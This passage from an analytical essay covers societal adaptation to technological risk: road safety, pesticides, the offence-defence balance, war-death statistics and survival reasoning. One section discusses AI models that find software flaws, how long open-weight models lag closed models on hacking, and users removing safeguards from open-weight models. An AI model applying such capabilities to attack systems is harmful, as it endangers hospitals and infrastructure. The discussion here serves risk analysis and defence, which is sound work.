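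The cycle resembles Lindblom's, but it gives forecasting a larger role, because people can assess a risk before anyone has suffered from it. Any step can fail. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries. They do not claim that their framework predicts how well a society will adapt, so it is worth checking against a case with a long record.

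### A century of road deaths

The figures below are for the United States. Those for deaths and distances come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to Haddon's agency.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.1 | 12 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.0 | 29 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 | 26 |
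| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 2023 | 40,901 | 1.3 | 12 |

American road deaths per mile driven fell by about 95 per cent between 1921 and 2023. At the 1921 rate, about 780,000 people would have died on American roads in 2023. This is a very successful adaptation by the definition used here, which takes the spread of the technology as given. But Americans drove about nineteen times as far per head in 2023 as in 1921, so the average person was as likely to die on the road as a century earlier.

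Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology saved about 610,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Seat belts also show how much the benefit of a safety device depends on law and habit. New American cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one person in seven wore one. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them in 1984, and by 2023 more than nine in ten people wore them.

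Better roads helped too. American interstate highways, which separate opposing traffic and have no crossroads, have roughly half as many deaths per mile as other roads. Licensing came slowly and its effect is less certain. In 1930 only about half the states required a licence, and fewer tested new drivers. Some evidence comes from later rules that give teenagers full driving rights in stages. Chen, Baker and Li found in 2006 that these rules reduced fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers by about 11 per cent.

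Britain introduced a legal alcohol limit and roadside breath tests in 1967. The sociologist Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by about two-thirds at first, but that the effect faded as drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone. In the United States, crashes involving a driver over today's usual limit killed about 21,000 people in 1982 and about 12,400 in 2023. During those years states lowered their alcohol limits and raised the drinking age, while campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving made drunk driving shameful. Nobody can say with much confidence how much each of these changes contributed to the fall in deaths.

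The effect of the famous reforms is just as hard to judge. Congress first set national standards for car safety in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused manufacturers of selling dangerous cars. Deaths per mile fell by about 3.2 per cent a year from 1921 to 1966 and about 3.3 per cent a year from 1966 to 2014. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers in safer cars took more risks. Most later research finds that this extra risk-taking offset much less of the benefit, and progress might have slowed without the standards once the easier improvements had been made. Still, the steady decline looks more like Lindblom's many small steps than a single turning point.

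The British statistician Reuben Smeed noticed in 1949 that the decline followed a pattern across countries. With *n* vehicles and *p* people, annual deaths were roughly 0.0003 × (*np*²)^(1/3), so doubling the number of vehicles per person cuts deaths per vehicle by about 37 per cent. The formula predicts adaptation without specifying which safety measures people will invent. But it badly underestimated how much safer roads could become. For Britain in 2023, it gives about 17,000 deaths, while the actual number was about 1,600.

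Adaptation also varied between countries with similar cars. Britain and Sweden now have two to three road deaths per 100,000 people, compared with twelve in the United States. Adaptation can reverse too, as it did in the United States, where pedestrian deaths rose by more than three-quarters between 2009 and 2023.

Car crashes had killed about one and a half million Americans by the time Congress acted on vehicle safety in 1966, and the total is now about four million. Some of these deaths were unavoidable because the remedies did not exist yet, but surgeons were already recommending padded dashboards in the 1930s. For decades manufacturers and safety campaigns mostly blamed careless drivers, so few people asked why cars had steering columns that could impale a driver who made a mistake.

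### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The lives lost while societies learn are a reason to try to prevent harm in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that trying to do so often makes people less safe. He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

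Much of Wildavsky's argument concerns harms that people overlook because they result from caution. A government that keeps a new drug off the market spares patients its side effects, but other patients may die of the disease it would have treated. Money spent on preventing a hypothetical danger is also unavailable for hospitals or fire brigades, which help against many dangers, including ones nobody predicted. And people who are not allowed to try things make fewer mistakes to learn from. He recommended relying on anticipation only when people can predict what will go wrong and know what to do about it. People have predicted the social effects of technologies poorly, so his rule would leave most of those effects to resilience.

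The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in March 1979 was an early test of this view, because Wildavsky had just published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to American Scientist, Wildavsky (1979) replied that accidents show that risk is part of life. That is true, but it doesn't answer the worry about how bad the next accident might be.

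Wildavsky gave a better answer in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), which accepts that when a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. *Searching for Safety* likewise allows that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. He therefore disagrees with more cautious people mostly about how many dangers are of this kind. Sorting the dangers requires some foresight, even if only enough to recognise that a mistake could be enormous.

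### Trial and error with precautions

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, who had both worked for Lindblom at Yale, asked in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) why dangerous civilian technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States. They began with the common belief that regulators had botched the job, and examined what regulators had done about toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming.

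Pesticides were the most surprising case, because trial and error worked better than had seemed possible. Soon after farmers began spraying orchards in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and some bees in a net, sprayed the tree, and found that many of the bees died. By the 1890s government advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and the farmers quickly complied.

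People were slower to respond to arsenic on fruit. Inspectors in Boston began seizing contaminated apples and pears in 1919, but federal officials spent years trying to persuade growers to clean their fruit, with little success. Then, in late 1925 and early 1926, British newspapers printed nearly a thousand articles and cartoons about poisoned American apples, and the British government threatened to ban American produce. Exporters soon reduced the arsenic. Fruit sold in the United States also improved, but the farm lobby kept the permitted levels higher than in Britain. Lindblom's watchdogs did bring about a response, but the most effective ones were the British press and government.

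Regulators could not treat nuclear reactors in the same way, since a single error might have been intolerable. They assumed engineers and operators would make mistakes, and required designs that would prevent a mistake from becoming a disaster. At first they relied on strong buildings to contain any release of radiation. When reactors became so large that the buildings might not contain a release, regulators put more effort into backup cooling systems.

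Morone and Woodhouse considered genetic engineering the best model. In the 1970s scientists feared that bacteria carrying genes from other organisms might escape and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiments and required the rest to use secure laboratories and bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. Researchers then tested some of the worst possibilities. As these tests and thousands of ordinary experiments turned up no harm, the agency gradually relaxed the rules.

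From these cases they derived a general approach: guard against the worst errors, be cautious when the danger is uncertain, test what can be tested, deal with the most serious risks first, and keep learning from experience. This is Lindblom's method with a limit on how much harm a mistake can do. They thought trial and error works well only when people can bear the consequences of errors and get clear information about them fairly soon. When these conditions don't hold, they advised trying to create them. If results take too long to arrive, people can pursue several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with different ways of enriching uranium. If causes are hard to tell apart, a small trial programme may help. If real errors would do too much harm, people can learn from simulated ones, as pilots do when they practise emergencies.

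The book's evidence is weaker than its advice. Morone and Woodhouse left out military technology and countries other than the United States, which excluded the 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed several thousand people. They acknowledged that luck and delayed effects might explain part of the American record, and delay did turn out to matter. They found it reassuring that organophosphate pesticides had replaced more persistent ones, but in 2000 American regulators began withdrawing chlorpyrifos, one of the most common organophosphates, from household use because of the danger to children.

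They thought the international cooperation needed to protect the ozone layer was improbable, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which led to the phase-out of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Scientists had predicted the damage from theory in 1974, before anyone had observed it, and measurements over Antarctica in 1985 made the danger hard to dismiss. Wildavsky's rule permits this kind of anticipation, since people knew both what was going wrong and which chemicals to replace.

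### Adaptation that came too late for many

Over a century, a society can adapt well to a technology even though many people work their whole lives without benefiting from it. The economic historian Robert Allen documented such a delay in British wages in his 2009 article "Engels' Pause", named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. According to Allen, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

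Wages grew by about 0.2 per cent a year in the earlier period and 1.3 per cent in the later one. A worker born in 1780 would have been 60 by the time the faster growth began. Workers whom the machines replaced did worse than these averages. Cotton handloom weavers lost more than half their earnings between about 1805 and the 1830s, and most were too old or too poor to benefit from the better jobs that came later.

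Allen argues that new machinery made capital more valuable, so profits took a growing share of income, and factory owners reinvested them. Wages rose with output only once capital had become plentiful. If he is right, much of the recovery came from this investment rather than from anyone noticing the harm and correcting it, though factory laws and trade unions may have helped. Rapid population growth also held wages down. Historians disagree about the size of the pause in wage growth because their estimates depend on which prices and wages they use, but even on more optimistic estimates, workers waited decades for most of the gains.

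### When people can learn from their errors

These cases suggest five conditions for learning from error. One is that people notice the harm, which was easy when bees died but hard when arsenic built up in orchard soil. By the 1920s some soils contained more than forty times the natural amount of arsenic, although a farming magazine had warned of the danger in 1891. Evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.

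People also have to attribute the harm to the right cause. As long as they blamed crashes entirely on drivers, they had little reason to redesign cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies tend to manage risks better when they understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. A mistaken diagnosis can occasionally be useful. In 1925 newspapers around Philadelphia wrongly blamed an outbreak of illness on sprayed fruit, and the inspectors who investigated found apples with dangerously high residues.

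The harm from any one mistake has to be limited, so that enough people and institutions remain to correct it. After a car crash, the rest of the country can still build a better road, but some catastrophes would allow no second try. The harm must also be reversible for society as a whole, even if not for the victims. A government can lower a speed limit next year and expect fewer road deaths, but it cannot restore an extinct species, and polluted groundwater may take centuries to recover. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable decisions is partly a way of meeting these two conditions in advance.

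Finally, the harm has to grow more slowly than people respond to it. If a response takes twenty years, a harm that doubles every ten years will have grown fourfold by then, and one that doubles every two years will have grown about a thousandfold. An early warning makes this easier because people can prepare before the danger becomes widespread, during a period known as an adaptation buffer.

The conditions make learning possible, but somebody still has to act on what people learn. The handloom weavers' poverty was visible, and they repeatedly asked Parliament to set a minimum wage. Parliament turned them down in 1808 and again in the 1830s, when hardly any of them could vote.

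## When does defence catch up with attack?

Most of the harms in the previous section were accidental. Nobody sprayed apples to poison people, and a crash barrier that works this year will probably work next year. Attackers, however, study a society's defences and look for gaps, so adaptation also depends on how hard they try.

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of defending successfully. If a country needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easy, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first.

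### Is the idea too vague?

The political scientist Jack Levy concluded in 1984 that the concept of an offence-defence balance was too vague to be useful. Writers had used it to mean how easy it is to conquer territory, what features weapons have, how many resources an attacker needs, or how much a country gains by striking first. These don't always go together. For example, two countries with vulnerable nuclear missiles both have a strong incentive to strike first, even if neither could occupy the other's territory. A theory that is true for one meaning may therefore be false for another.

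In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann replied by choosing one meaning for the balance, the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. They treated the advantage of striking first separately, and argued that critics had exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Davis, Finel and colleagues continued the dispute in the same journal, in *Correspondence*.

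People can misjudge the balance even when it is clearly defined. Before 1914 European governments failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defence, and expected a much shorter war than they got. The balance in computer security is also hard to judge, because attackers and defenders use many of the same tools. Rebecca Slayton, replying to reviewers on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, proposed comparing the skills and resources each side needs instead of sorting technologies into offensive and defensive ones. She thinks defence is usually more complex than attack.

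Levy's objection is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims, such as that computers favour attack. It is weaker against claims about a particular kind of attack between particular opponents. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use the concept in this narrower way.

### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that describing the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1, assumes that the ratio is the same at every level of spending. On that assumption, if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million just overcomes $2 million. But a wall along a whole border gives far more than twice the protection of a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk round the half-wall. Spending can therefore change the balance even if the technology stays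 the same.

A contest success function is a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for every combination of spending by attacker and defender. Success might mean the land an army captures or the number of software flaws a hacker can use.

In a simplified version of their software model, with invented numbers, a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. The average number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 9 when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9. Better searching by both sides helps the attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but the advantage shrinks once the defenders can find and fix nearly all of them.

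Their own formula also allows the two sides to make unequal efforts. With *N* flaws, and with the attacker's effort *A* and the defender's effort *D* measured by how many flaws each would find on average, the expected number of usable flaws is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*.

Better tools count as more effort, so progress in automatic flaw-finding can move both sides along this curve even if neither hires anyone.

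Defence may have to improve a great deal before it is good enough, because attackers sometimes need only one flaw. If a system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one, there is still a 63 per cent chance that attackers will find at least one that defenders have missed.

The model assumes that there are a finite number of flaws and that developers add no new ones. In practice developers keep writing code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than developers create them. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that relaxing this second assumption doesn't remove the basic pattern, and that defenders benefit if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they used similar tools.

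The most doubtful assumption is that everyone installs the fixes. If only half of all computers have them, the average number of usable flaws per computer is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if every computer has the fixes | Usable flaws if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 50 |

In the last column, defence never catches up. If half the computers or fewer have the fixes, every improvement in searching for flaws helps the attackers, until both sides find every flaw. For example, a hospital that cannot update an old scanner gains nothing when someone discovers another flaw in it.

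Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall in a model of invasions. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their troops along the coast. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans might have defended every likely beach properly.

Missile defence, by contrast, does not seem to catch up with attack when both sides build more weapons. Suppose that each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at each missile. A quarter of the missiles get through on average, so if the attacker goes from 10 missiles to 100 and the defender adds interceptors in proportion, the number of hits rises from 2.5 to 25. The defender could avoid this only by filling every possible path with interceptors, which would probably get in one another's way.

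The economist Tom Cunningham writes in an informal draft that better searching favours defenders if they can plug the holes they find, but favours attackers if defenders can only watch the holes, because nobody can watch everything at once. Forgery may be even worse for defenders, because inspecting a fake more closely does not help if it looks exactly like the real thing.

### The adaptation buffer

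Even when defence wins in the end, people can suffer serious harm first. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner therefore urged societies to make the most of the adaptation buffer, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

Toner objected to a proposal to keep dangerous AI systems away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. Although the most advanced AI system costs more and more to build, she argued, the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good laptop a couple of years later. She compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would first watch enrichment plants and eventually everyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

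She thinks there are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay releasing a capability, which is a temporary form of capability control, or researchers can forecast it earlier so that people start preparing sooner. These forecasts only need to predict what a technology will be able to do a few years ahead, which is the kind of forecast people have been best at.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI systems, estimated how long this buffer is for hacking. It compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or stop its users from removing the safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months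 earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

If a hospital group starts a 12-month project to secure its network on the day the closed model comes out, it will be exposed for 5 to 8 months after an equally capable model becomes freely available. With the earlier gap, it would have been exposed for 2 to 6 months. An organisation that waits for the first attack before it starts will be exposed for the full 12 months.

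The estimate is rough. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the higher one from longer attacks on simulated networks with no staff trying to stop the intruder. AISI said it could not tell whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump made in April by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did better than the ones in this estimate but still fell far short of the leading American models. The buffer may therefore be longer for the newest and most dangerous skills.

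Toner does not promise that a buffer will be long enough. Somebody might invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several new threats might arrive together. Her argument is also limited to people who misuse AI. A later section discusses AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

### What defenders did with early access in 2026

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. It withheld the model from the public because it thought existing safeguards were too weak. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives the early results. Outside security firms checked some of the figures, but they come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its product works.

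Finding flaws became much easier. The partners found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

Anthropic also used the model to look for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code that volunteers often maintain. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 of those as serious.

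Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75, or about 14 per cent. The company had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't write fixes quickly enough, and many were already dealing with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI.

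These numbers understate how quickly the maintainers fixed flaws, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but the true average is longer if that figure covers only flaws already fixed. A fix also protects users only once they install it, and the 75 does not measure installation.

Companies repairing their own code moved faster because they didn't need to wait for a volunteer. Customers used a less capable, publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But more access mainly helps find flaws. In the simplified model, better searching guarantees that defence wins only if people also install the fixes, so paying maintainers and replacing old equipment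 may now do more good than another search.

### Why biology is harder

A developer can copy a software fix a million times for almost nothing, whereas each dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured, kept cold, transported and injected. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, but at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine. In the extreme case of smallpox, 181 years passed between Edward Jenner's test of a vaccine in 1796 and the last natural infection in 1977.

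A long buffer therefore matters more in biology, and people have to use it to build factories and stockpiles as well as to do research. Toner's suggestions, offered as a sketch and not as expert advice, include stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI systems that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to.

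Defenders also have some advantages in biology because attacks are physical. Attackers need materials and laboratory skills, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying. Some defences work against many diseases at once. A good mask filters out even a virus that nobody has identified, whereas a software developer has to find each flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, and it isn't obvious whether defences against such attacks could ever become nearly complete, as their model requires.

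### Should people build the defences first?

If buffers are short and defences are slow to build, one response is to start on the defences before the danger appears. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues made this case in 2022, arguing that governments and funders should delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. They called this "differential technology development". Technologies that reduce risk include safety features for a dangerous technology, separate defences against it, and safer substitutes that provide the same benefit, such as solar power in place of coal.

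Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more political argument in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He favours technologies such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and secure software, partly because a society that is easy to defend has less need for a powerful authority to keep it safe. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped its people govern themselves. Restricting dangerous technologies, by contrast, requires people to trust whoever enforces the restrictions.

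Von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful technologies from harmful ones for long. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help the software's owner fix them or help a thief break in. But even then, people can control who gets the technology first. Masks and air filters are easier to classify, because they are of little use for attacking anyone. Building defences first also requires less foresight than predicting a technology's long-run effects, since a government can improve hospital ventilation without knowing which disease will come next.

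The strategy can backfire when the defences are weapons. Suppose two hostile countries have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles would still get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the other side's missiles, the shield can stop the 100 that remain. The other country therefore has reason to build more missiles, or to launch them at the first warning, which would make a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983 more dangerous. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that limited their missile defences. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

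Partial improvements in defence may also make wars worse. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, Bressler and Dafoe, 2024) uses a mathematical model of states arming against one another. States did best when defence had a large advantage, because they could deter attacks cheaply. A large advantage for attack made war likely, but the wars were shorter and less destructive. States did worst when attack had a moderate advantage, because they had to spend heavily on deterrence and the wars they did fight were longer and more destructive. In this model, if attack starts out very easy, strengthening defence could leave a country worse off until defence has improved a great deal.

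These objections apply best to states that arm against each other, and are much weaker for defences that everybody can share. A published software fix protects rivals as well as friends, so it gives nobody a new reason to strike first. But many governments are thought to keep some of the software flaws they discover secret for use against their enemies, which also leaves those flaws unfixed in the computers of their own hospitals and power stations.

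## What does survival so far prove?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in a 2023 post, "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes", that wars have not killed a growing share of the world's people. One might expect that share to grow if new technologies often gave attackers a large and lasting advantage.

### Tabarrok's graph and O'Keefe's reply

Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per head from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a lot from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies fought with swords and horses in 1640 and with tanks and aircraft in 1940. He adds that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s without hackers overrunning the internet, and that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. He suggests that the balance between attack and defence is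 stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has his own secrets to protect, so a technology that makes attacking easier may not change which side has the advantage. Tabarrok therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the next technology to be different.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objected that deaths in war do not measure the balance between offence and defence. Worldwide deaths also depend on how many wars break out, how long they last and how many people governments will sacrifice before giving up. Strong defences may make wars rarer but longer and bloodier, as in the First World War, so the death rate could stay level even if the balance changed a lot. O'Keefe thinks territory would be a better guide. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control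 about 30 per cent of the world's land, and no four groups controlled nearly as much 100,000 years ago. This may mean conquest has become easier, though better roads and administration would also have helped states grow.

Tabarrok's computing example has a similar problem. People bank online because encryption made it reasonably safe. If attackers had kept the advantage, there would be less money online to steal, and the internet might look just as secure as it does now.

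The graph also makes the death rate look steadier than it was, because its vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the rate by ten. The rate ranged from roughly 1 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year.

Even if the balance between attack and defense always returns to normal, a temporary advantage for attackers can destroy a society. O'Keefe points out that a conquered people gains nothing when its conqueror later has to go on the defensive.

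He also thought that the worst wars were getting deadlier, because the graph shows no conflict above 100 deaths per 100,000 before 1600 and several per century afterwards. A commenter offered another explanation. The English Civil War killed around 4.5 per cent of the population but hardly affected the world total, whereas much of the world was fighting at once in the two world wars. O'Keefe later gave the apparent trend less weight, after another reader argued that war deaths are too erratic for a few bad cases to establish one.

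### Why a few quiet decades prove little

War deaths are erratic because they have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights had a heavy-tailed distribution with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people in random order would see long runs of tiny people, and then a giant who completely changed the average.

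Clauset studied 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Their battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. The two world wars account for most of the deaths. Above about 7,000 deaths, the probability of a war with *x* deaths is roughly proportional to *x*^(−1.53). This implies that about 30 per cent of the wars above any given size in that range are at least ten times that size, whereas no adult has ever been twice the average height.

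Clauset called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or about one every six years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or about one every thirteen. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical list. Although nothing about war changed after 1945 in these simulated histories, 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

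Clauset estimated that large wars would have to stay this rare for about a century after 2003 before luck became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5 per cent standard. Having no large wars at all would have shortened the wait by only a few decades, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ruled out that possibility. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset put the wait at 100 to 140 years and said that a model that included who fought, where and why might shorten it.

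Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which covers 565 conflicts, including civil wars, over two thousand years. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average. If they come at random at that rate, the chance of a 60-year gap is e^(−60/93), or about 52 per cent, so sixty years without one is no sign of progress. Adjusting death tolls for the growth of the world's population shortens the average interval to 35 years and lowers the chance of a 60-year gap to about 18 per cent. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the frequency of large wars over the last 500 years. They also calculated that the average size of past wars understates the size to expect by a factor of roughly two to three, because the worst possible wars are missing from the record.

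Many of the old death tolls are little more than guesses. A common figure for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million, which Cirillo and Taleb say could be ten times too high. But their estimate of how heavy the tail is barely changed when they varied the death tolls or left out some wars.

None of this proves that the peace since 1945 is luck. Clauset acknowledges that with only 95 wars, he can rule out a dramatic change but not a moderate one. Alliances, trade and nuclear deterrence may well have made large wars rarer. He also assumes that new wars start at a constant rate. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds instead that the intervals between conflicts are heavy-tailed. If so, long quiet periods are more common than a constant rate would produce, which makes them even weaker evidence of change.

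In 1857 the historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that wars had been becoming less frequent for a very long time, and mentioned the nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War. The American Civil War began four years later. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, quotes Buckle's passage while criticising the present-day belief in a lasting peace.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

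The same problem affects the period since August 1945, in which no government has used a nuclear weapon in war. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of at least one event in a century.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the yearly risk. If that risk is a constant *r*, the chance of 81 quiet years is (1 − *r*)^81. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3.6 per cent, so at the 95 per cent level the record is compatible with any constant risk up to about 3.6 per cent a year.

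| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without an event | Chance of at least one event in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The years without nuclear use favour the lower figures. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 0.1 and 3 per cent were equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 11 to 1. But the record favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about 2 to 1, and the two imply very different risks over a century. Ruling out 1 per cent at the same 95 per cent level would take 298 years without nuclear use, or until 2243.

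The risk was probably higher in 1962 than in 1995. If the risk varied, the 3.6 per cent limit applies to the average over the 81 years, not to any particular year, and especially not to a future year in which weapons and governments have changed. Near-misses such as Goldsboro and Petrov's false alarm provide some extra evidence, but people disagree about how close they came to disaster.

Survival is much better evidence about dangers that have hardly changed. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000 for the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall use this kind of reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They leave out nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change because earlier humans did not face them.

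### Can survivors learn from having survived?

This calculation may be flawed, because if an asteroid had killed all humans 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to count the years. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen, because they can find traces only of disasters that their ancestors survived.

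Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. Half are safe, with a 1 per cent chance that a catastrophe kills everyone over a given period, and half are dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance. On average, 495 safe planets and 250 dangerous ones still have inhabitants at the end of the period. If the survivors estimate the risk by counting their own past extinctions, those on all 745 planets get zero, which is far too low for the dangerous planets.

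In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts that nobody could discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates of the risk. The planets example shows why he might be right. At the start, an inhabitant had an even chance of living on a safe planet. Of the 745 surviving planets, 495 are safe, so a survivor who concludes that her planet is probably safe has a 66 per cent chance of being right. Survival is therefore still evidence of low risk, though not of zero risk.

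A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that there is only one Earth, and that its inhabitants were bound to find themselves alive whatever the risk was. But the philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. Although she could not have observed her own death, she would still be sensible to suspect that they missed on purpose. The two sides disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence or have to take it for granted.

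The dispute matters most for estimates of extinction risk. It makes little difference to the nuclear calculation, because most possible uses of nuclear weapons would leave plenty of people alive to record them.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

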